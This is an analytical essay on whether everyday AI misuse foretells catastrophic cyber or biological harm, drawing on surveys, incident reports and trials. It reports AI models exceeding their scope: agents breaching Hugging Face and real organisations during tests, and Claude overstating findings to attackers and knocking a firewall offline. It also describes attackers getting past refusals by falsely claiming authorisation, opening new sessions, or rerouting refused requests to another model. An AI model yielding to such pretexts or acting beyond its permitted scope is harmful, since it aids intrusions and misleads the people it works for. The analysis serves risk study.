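The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the danger elsewhere. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the subjects they said they knew, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

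Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. These were the highest figures among the five risks they rated most severe. With "pragmatic" measures, both fell to about 12%.

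The survey and the MIT tracker use the same list of 24 risks, so they are easy to compare. The surveyed experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic even if pragmatic measures are taken. They put fraud between 5% and 10%, somewhat below cyberattacks and weapons. But in the incident data, fraud cases outnumber cyberattacks and weapons cases by more than three to one.

The mismatch does not rule out a common cause, since a supporter of the pyramid would expect many small harms below a few feared large ones. But it does mean that a rise in the total number of incidents may consist almost entirely of fraud, in which case an analyst could learn very little from it about the risks that the experts rated highest.

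The figure for fraud is also hard to interpret, because small losses can add up. One expert argued that losses from AI-enabled scams already exceed $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over five years. That total would be a catastrophe by the survey's definition, but the scams would still be minor misuse in the sense used here. They can ruin millions of people without making a single enormous attack more likely.

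The 21% figures are also less precise than they look. The plausible range for cyberattacks and weapons is 15.1% to 27.5%, which reflects only variation among the experts, not the chance that they are all mistaken. That category includes autonomous weapons built by governments as well as individual attackers using chatbots. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and that people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

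I therefore trust the survey as a record of what specialists worry about, but give its percentages much less weight. The incident databases record events that happened, but they miss most of what matters for a catastrophe that hasn't. The two sources overlap most on cyberattacks, because attackers have already used AI in real intrusions that investigators can examine step by step.

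## Has low-grade AI hacking foreshadowed serious attacks?

Several serious AI-assisted hacks had smaller forerunners, but the forerunners that gave useful warning involved the same attackers or exposed the same weakness. The total number of low-grade cases has been a poor guide to serious attacks. Hacking is the best place to look for a link between minor and catastrophic misuse because it shares causes with spam and fraud, and because companies have published hundreds of cases. None clearly amounts to catastrophic misuse, so "serious" here means very large thefts, espionage against governments and intrusions into essential services.

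### From phishing emails to extortion

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using OpenAI's models. The groups used them to debug code, translate technical papers, research their targets and draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. OpenAI thought its models added little to what the groups could already do with ordinary tools, and Microsoft said the two companies had not found any significant attack that used the models.

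Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who had used AI to carry out break-ins rather than just prepare for them. Claude Code, which can write and run software, scanned for vulnerable systems, helped him get into networks, sorted the stolen files and estimated how much each victim could pay. He may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. He threatened to publish their data unless they paid sums ranging from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic does not report what anyone paid, so the financial damage is unknown. This still counts as minor misuse, though close to the upper end.

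*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public collection of reported attacks, shows the same change on a larger scale. It lists 27 attacks from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. These are published reports, not a sample of all attacks, and only 57 of the collection's 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. Companies may also have become more eager to publicise cases in which AI acted on its own. Still, the growing share of attacks that AI partly carried out is more informative than the rise in the number of reported attacks.

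### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a more serious operation in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the group stole passwords and internal data, but did not estimate the cost.

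The group's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. But Claude claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings.

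Outside experts doubted the more dramatic claims. Dan Goodin collected several objections for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the group had few successes and relied on familiar hacking tools. Anthropic's report also lacks the technical traces that would let other investigators check its account.

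The 80–90% figure measures AI's share of the work, not uplift. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though more slowly or with more staff.

### The same excuse worked repeatedly

The extortion case did foreshadow GTG-1002 in one important respect, because both attackers got Claude to help by claiming to be authorised security testers. They had different motives, and Anthropic does not suggest that they knew each other. Anthropic identified the extortion campaign in June 2025, about three months before it detected the spies. An investigator who asked then which safeguard had failed would have found a weakness that the spies also exploited.

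Anthropic responded to the extortion by banning the criminal's accounts, starting work on a classifier for this kind of activity and adding a new detection method. These measures may have helped it notice GTG-1002, but they didn't keep the group from starting.

Claiming to have permission still worked in 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator whose request Claude refused because it recognised a real organisation's live system. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission and got the help he wanted. According to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026), an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies was also repeatedly asked for proof of authorisation and eventually got past those requests.

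This is good evidence for the narrow version of the common-cause hypothesis, because the same control failed against both criminals and spies. It is weaker evidence for the prevention claim, because a company that refused everyone who claimed authorisation would also turn away genuine security testers.

### The gravest cases of 2026

The table below lists five of the most serious cases. The second and third come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The account of the Binance theft comes mainly from The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

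| Case | Attacker | AI's part | Reported damage | Earlier related events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | One person | Claude Code issued about three-quarters of the commands; GPT-4.1 analysed stolen data | Access to 400 million records | The 2025 extortion case, with no known link between the attackers |
| GTG-20006, disrupted by August 2026 | Suspected Russian state spies | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, sorted stolen data | Over 20 organisations targeted; more than 300,000 identity records stolen | Years of espionage by Midnight Blizzard, if the attribution is right |
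| ShinyHunters affiliates, disrupted by August 2026 | Criminals seeking ransoms | Found passwords and keys; did nearly all the work in one large theft | Over a terabyte of data from one company; data on about 200 customers of another | The collective's earlier data thefts |
| Six organisations, June 2026 | Suspected ransomware operator | Explored networks, ranked databases, copied files | Stolen data; an Australian energy utility's firewall knocked offline | Two earlier break-ins by the same operator |
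| Binance, October 2026 | North Korean hackers, according to the FBI | Attackers used the company's own AI tool to reach other computers | Over $6.3 billion stolen, of which about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted | The Bybit theft of 2025; a break-in at Binance in June |

In four of the five cases the attackers probably had a record, but mostly not one of minor AI misuse. Midnight Blizzard is the Russian group behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which reached several US government departments in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. These groups were dangerous before they adopted AI, so an analyst would have learned more from knowing who they were than from counting phishing emails.

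The Mexican case fits the idea of new capability better, as do others in Anthropic's 2026 report. Two members of a group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates in China's Hunan province. Their automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A single French-speaking activist broke into European political websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, but the claim is plausible given how much these few people did.

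Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, is less impressed by the skill involved. He told NDTV, in *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, that attackers still get in through easy, long-known weaknesses and then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. He said state hackers using AI were still far from matching the best humans. Butts and Anthropic could both be right, because speed can make an attack very damaging even if it isn't technically brilliant.

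The Australian case also shows that chance can play a part in deliberate harm, where it had seemed largely absent. Claude tried to change the utility's firewall settings, failed, then uploaded an edited configuration, after which nobody could reach the firewall. The attacker seems to have been after data, but if a similar mistake had disabled equipment that controls the power supply, it could have caused an unintended blackout.

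### Binance

The Binance theft had the clearest precursors. In June 2026, a tampered software installer infected the computer of an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallet systems. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the affected passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues were. In September they used a fake job interview to get another employee to download a malicious coding assignment. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' devices, and nine days later they emptied the wallets.

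Binance also says it blocked 57 attacks with suspected links to North Korea in 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation. The FBI used the same name for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea's leadership rejects the accusation about Binance.

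All this would have given a good idea of who might attack Binance and how, though not when. The 57 blocked attempts were few, but each was the same kind of event as the eventual theft. Thousands of scams aimed at Binance's customers would have been much less informative.

The theft is less clearly a case of AI misuse. The attackers used AI on their way to the wallets, but it was Binance's own tool, and they might have found another route without it. The loss was enormous, but it fell on one company, which said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. The case is better treated as a major cyber theft with some AI involvement than as the first catastrophe from AI misuse.

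### Stolen AI accounts

Stealing the digital keys that companies use to access AI models is one minor crime that feeds directly into serious attacks. Someone with a stolen key can run an attack at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

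These thefts can happen in bulk. Help Net Security reports that an operation called Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys between 5 April and 23 May 2026. A single stolen key does little damage, but it can let an attacker evade the account bans that AI companies rely on. A rise in key thefts is therefore a more relevant warning of serious attacks than an equal rise in spam.

A Russian-speaking extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. This near miss still matters more than many successful frauds, because success would have given a criminal a more capable system than the public had.

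### Breaches without a malicious user

Some of the most alarming AI hacks of 2026 were accidents rather than misuse. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Nobody had told the agents to harm these organisations, so the breaches count as neither minor nor serious misuse, but they are still evidence of what AI systems can do.

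### More break-ins, but not always worse ones

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), and most reported sharp increases in break-ins in October 2026, many of them between 30% and 100%. At Rapid7, incidents rose 41% from the previous October. But Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, said the growth was in lower-level intrusions and the number of severe incidents had held steady.

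At Rapid7, minor incidents rose without a matching rise in severe ones, which is evidence against a simple correlation between the two. But Rapid7 is only one company, and severe incidents may lag behind minor ones or be too rare to show a change within a month. Two other companies, Sophos and Huntress, saw no overall increase. The survey also can't show how much of the surge was due to AI.

AI also makes the number of break-ins harder to interpret, because one cheap campaign can add a hundred to the count without any increase in the number of attackers. Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI* reports that the security firm NorForge found a hacker whose AI agents had attacked more than 1,200 company websites and breached over 100 of them for about $5,000, or $50 per breach. The companies said they had dealt with or contained the incidents.

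Some techniques seem to distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Targeted phishing and other common techniques were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk attackers. The best marker of high risk was using AI to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Only 54 attackers did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

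The share of attackers with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Someone tracking only phishing would have thought things were improving.

The scores measure Anthropic's level of concern, not the damage done, so they should be read with some caution. Hands-on work inside a network gets extra weight, so attackers who did it were bound to score higher. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their finding about common techniques is more persuasive, because the most frequent kinds of misuse added almost nothing to the scores even though the scoring system was built to find danger. GTG-1002 scored 100 with only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. It differed from them in linking its techniques into a largely automatic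 operation.

### What capability tests showed, and when

Researchers can also look for warnings in tests of the models themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it reported that GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on a fixed computing budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

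Progress also seems to have accelerated. The Institute estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.7 months as of early 2026. This raises the implied yearly increase from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

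The first complete run came too late to warn of the serious cases. GTG-1002 was active seven months earlier, and the intrusions in Mexico were over by mid-February. Real attackers did not need a model that could finish 32 steps alone, because they could choose weakly defended targets and step in when the model got stuck. The partial scores were more useful as a warning, since they were already rising when most reported misuse was still help with emails and code.

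It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's first signal came from its evaluations or from real attacks. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 case, it said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had also been tracking real attacks. It did not date the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether they came before the extortion case in June.

A test can show that a model is becoming capable of an attack before anyone tries it, but unlike incidents, it can't show who might try or which excuse will get past the safeguards. A test can also overstate the danger. The Institute's simulated network, for example, had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The April result may therefore be an early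 warning of attacks that will become possible once criminals can get similar systems.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is a useful comparison because it caused damage on a national scale without AI. Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, hid destructive malware in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The malware then copied itself across networks and reached multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

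Sandworm's earlier attacks in Ukraine had given plenty of warning before NotPetya. The group cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. The security company ESET found, in *TeleBots are back* (2017), that the group had also spread other malware in May 2017, about six weeks before NotPetya, through the same accounting software. The May attack was a precursor in the strict sense, since the attackers had already completed the step that would give them access to thousands of businesses.

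Worldwide spam rates would not have helped predict the 2017 NotPetya attack. According to the security company Kaspersky, spam made up about 55% of email in 2015, 58% in 2016 and 57% in 2017, which doesn't suggest an approaching disaster. Even a large increase would not have pointed to Ukraine as the target, Sandworm as the attacker or accounting software as the way in.

But Sandworm's earlier attacks were a poor guide to how much damage NotPetya would do. The power cuts lasted hours and stayed within Ukraine, so an analyst extrapolating from them would probably have expected another local disruption. NotPetya did far more damage because it could copy itself from one computer to the next. WannaCry, a self-copying attack that the US government blamed on North Korea, had demonstrated that danger in May 2017. The best forecast would have combined Sandworm's record in Ukraine with the self-copying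 method that a different attacker had just used.

These warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight, but they were good reasons to check Ukrainian software suppliers and to separate corporate networks, whether or not a bigger attack followed.

### A model of cyber risk

Instead of looking for warnings, researchers can estimate the risk of each kind of attack directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They started with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, then estimated how each factor changes as models do better on two hacking benchmarks.

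Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected total is 50 successful attacks and $100 million in damage a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected damage would rise to $400 million, even though each successful attack would still cost $2 million.

Murray and colleagues found that current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Low-grade hacking could therefore grow without equal growth in sophisticated attacks.

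The model's basic calculation does not treat extreme losses separately. It includes them in the estimated damage per attack, and its main result for each scenario is expected annual damage, which is an average. In the invented example, adding one $10 billion attack per century would raise expected damage by $100 million a year, the same amount that the 50 ordinary attacks contribute. The average does not distinguish between these two problems, although a government would prepare for them very differently.

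To account for uncertainty, Murray and colleagues collected ranges from experts rather than single numbers, then ran many simulations that drew values from those ranges. The spread in the results mostly reflects how unsure the experts are about the overall risk, not how bad the worst year might be. The experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities such as damage than for probabilities, so the model's uncertainty is greatest for damage, the factor that matters most in a catastrophe.

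The numbers also rest on thin evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the rest. The simulated experts tended to predict less additional risk than the humans, especially for more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The structure is more useful than the figures because it avoids the accident pyramid's main mistake. Each scenario has its own attackers, steps and damage, so a rise in phishing changes the estimate for an infrastructure attack only if someone can explain which of that estimate's four factors has changed.

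## Does everyday misuse say anything about biological attack?

Everyday AI misuse is almost no guide to the risk of a biological attack. Investigators can compare small, medium and very large hacking cases, but they have no similar range of biological cases. As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapons project on its own.

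A few years without an attack are only weak evidence of safety, so researchers have to look at biological attacks from before AI, accounts that AI companies have banned, and experiments on how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

### What people ask chatbots

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says that some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought even high school biology students could follow. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, outside experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, and US law did not require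 it to.

The count of these requests combines very different things, even though together they look like the base of a pyramid. Somebody who wants to poison a relative has little in common with somebody who wants to start an epidemic. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a California lawsuit in which a man alleges that his wife used ChatGPT to plan his murder with a poisonous plant. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Other users may be curious or testing the system. CybersecAsia notes that it is unclear whether similar requests to other AI companies were malicious or stress tests.

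Nobody can estimate how many of the hundreds of cases were dangerous, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have followed up on them. By visiting a user, the police might have found out whether that person had any materials or had only typed a question. NTI's *Risky Business*, which describes OpenAI's biological safeguards for an earlier product, lists contacting law enforcement as an option in extreme cases. Either OpenAI thought none of these cases was extreme enough, or it did not use that option when it should have.

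People who have used chatbots to plan real violence have mostly chosen simpler weapons. US officials said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. They also said that another AI program was used to plan the bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May, which killed the bomber and injured four people, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, has documented at least five lone attackers who consulted chatbots beforehand.

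These cases show that a person who wants to kill may well ask a chatbot for help. But they are not smaller versions of a biological attack, because building a bomb brings someone hardly any closer to having a pathogen.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The history of biological attacks before AI is a better test of whether small events foreshadow large ones, because some large ones have already happened. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to attack people with botulinum toxin or anthrax, and apparently harmed nobody. In the summer of 1993, its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo's Kameido district, and neighbours complained about the smell.

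Officials took a sample but did not identify it. *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi et al., 2004) reports that scientists tested the stored material between 1999 and 2001 and found a strain used in animal vaccines, which helps explain why nobody fell ill. A database of biological attacks compiled in 1994 would have had no entry for Kameido.

By then the sect was also making sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for their report *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the sect had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones.

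The Matsumoto attack was a clear precursor to the subway attack, because the same sect had used the same weapon on a smaller scale nine months earlier. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. They later found traces of sarin near the sect's compound and planned a raid, but the sect attacked the subway two days before it.

The biological failures are harder to interpret, even in hindsight. If officials had identified the anthrax in 1993, they would have learned that a wealthy, well-staffed group wanted to kill large numbers of people. They would also have learned that the group was bad at biology, which might have reassured them. The useful warning was about the sect's intentions, and it would have applied equally to a chemical attack.

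### The anthrax letters and the hoaxes

No known smaller attack preceded the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains.

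If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, any warning had to come from knowledge of him, and counting crimes by people without access to anthrax would not have helped. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that Ivins's history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it.

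The attack itself came in two batches, posted about three weeks apart, and the first gave a brief warning of the second. Doctors identified the first victim's illness as anthrax on 4 October, five days before the second batch was postmarked, but federal officials initially treated it as an isolated case that might have a natural cause.

Hoaxes were far more common than attacks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described a series of letters in late 1998 that falsely claimed to contain anthrax. Thousands of hoaxes and false alarms followed the real anthrax letters in 2001. One man, Clayton Waagner, sent more than 500 letters containing harmless powder to abortion clinics that autumn. Most of the minor incidents therefore came after the serious attack, and one offender accounted for a noticeable share of them.

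The earlier hoaxes did contain one useful clue, the method of delivery. Someone who studied them in 1999 could have seen that postal workers needed a plan for suspicious powder. But a hoaxer needs only an envelope and a harmless household powder, so even a tenfold increase in hoaxes would have been no evidence that anyone had obtained anthrax.

One case resembles a graded series, with a smaller poisoning before a larger one. In August 1984, two county officials in Oregon fell ill after drinking water given by members of the Rajneeshee religious commune, but nobody recognised this as a warning. The next month the group contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. Health investigators first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the group's role became known only a year later.

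Cases involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, have been more regular but have not escalated. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) begins its timeline with the 1978 murder of the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. The incidents it lists from 2003 to 2013 are mostly letters to politicians and small quantities found in private hands, and none killed anyone. One Ohio man told the FBI that he had made his ricin ten years before they found it, so the count of small cases is probably incomplete.

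Ricin also can't spread from person to person, so past ricin cases can't show how bad a contagious attack might be. Knowing who has ricin is sometimes more useful than counting cases. K99.1FM's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) reports the indictment of a man previously convicted over a 2012 plot to bomb a bridge. A court has not yet decided whether he is guilty of the new charge, but his earlier conviction would have given police a better reason to watch him than any national total of ricin cases.

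### Five research projects

AI companies may notice dangerous work that never becomes an incident. Anthropic included five biological cases in its September 2026 misuse report, and to its knowledge no company had published such cases before. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that sold scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had set it up so that when Claude refused a request, the request went to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts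 in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, much of it clerical. The classifiers worked better here than in the fifth case, where a scientist redesigned toxins largely unhindered. They aim to keep novices from making known weapons, but that scientist was an expert working on new compounds.

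None of the five was an attempted biological attack, even a small one. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, and says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of risky virus research, collected reactions to the cases. His *Anthropic Park 2* cites a remark from a news report in *Science* that there won't be five more warnings before something bad happens. This is close to Heinrich's reasoning, but it treats five research projects as five failed attacks. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, saying it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to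 a state weapons programme.

Wain-Hobson objects that such caution overlooks the researchers' efforts to hide who they were. Concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic blocks access from their countries, so even a scientist studying cancer there would have to hide his location. The block does less to explain why the fifth researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports.

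The five cases have one link to everyday misuse, the trade in covert access to AI models. The third case, a grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of its logins used the same proxy servers as a network of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A dating scam in the same report, in which AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, also depended on resellers. Shutting down a reseller could therefore hinder both fraud and risky biology. This is good evidence of a shared weakness, but the number of people the dating apps deceived can't be used to estimate how many virologists were using the same route.

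Five biological cases, chosen because they were notable, cannot support the kind of comparison that Anthropic made of 832 banned hacking accounts.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people AI and others only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to these two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

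The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Only nine of the 153 did, and AI made no clear difference.

| Completion of the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasts were wrong about both groups. Even the people with AI did much worse than experts had expected of people without it. Anyone who judged the danger by the models' scores on biology tests, where the models often beat experts, would have made a similar mistake.

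With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

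Other results suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and its members learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But heavier AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

The models' mistakes also mattered. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models can make fewer mistakes even if they can't give a novice manual skill.

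Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which would make their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks and used models that are now more than a year old, which would make it harder. Because they were novices, the result is weak evidence about experts such as the scientists in Anthropic's report.

No one has published a randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, also compares novices with and without AI (reported in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). But its tasks are done on a computer, so it can't show whether the newer models help with laboratory work.

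### How developers rate the risk

AI companies still have to decide how dangerous each new model is. Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with producing chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its protections for CB-1 include classifiers that check conversations in real time, later monitoring, limits on access, and rewards for people who find flaws.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

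These judgements are based on tests of the models and a good deal of caution. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for current models, so it restricts a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5. That uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not show that current models could meaningfully help such a user.

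The Decoder reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but it should affect a company's choice of safeguards, not its judgment of how dangerous the model is without them.

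### Waiting for a small attack

The best argument against relying on capability tests is that they may greatly overstate the danger. When the New York Times published conversations in which chatbots described how to make and spread biological weapons, AI companies replied that the answers were not enough to cause real harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but experts cited by GNET also stress that an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the experts' view, at least for novices using 2025 models.

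The reply is that better evidence might arrive too late. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons are "demonstrably effective". Scientists made the viruses in the title with AI and nobody was attacked, so the warning is about capability. In one such project, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria (Hindustan Times).

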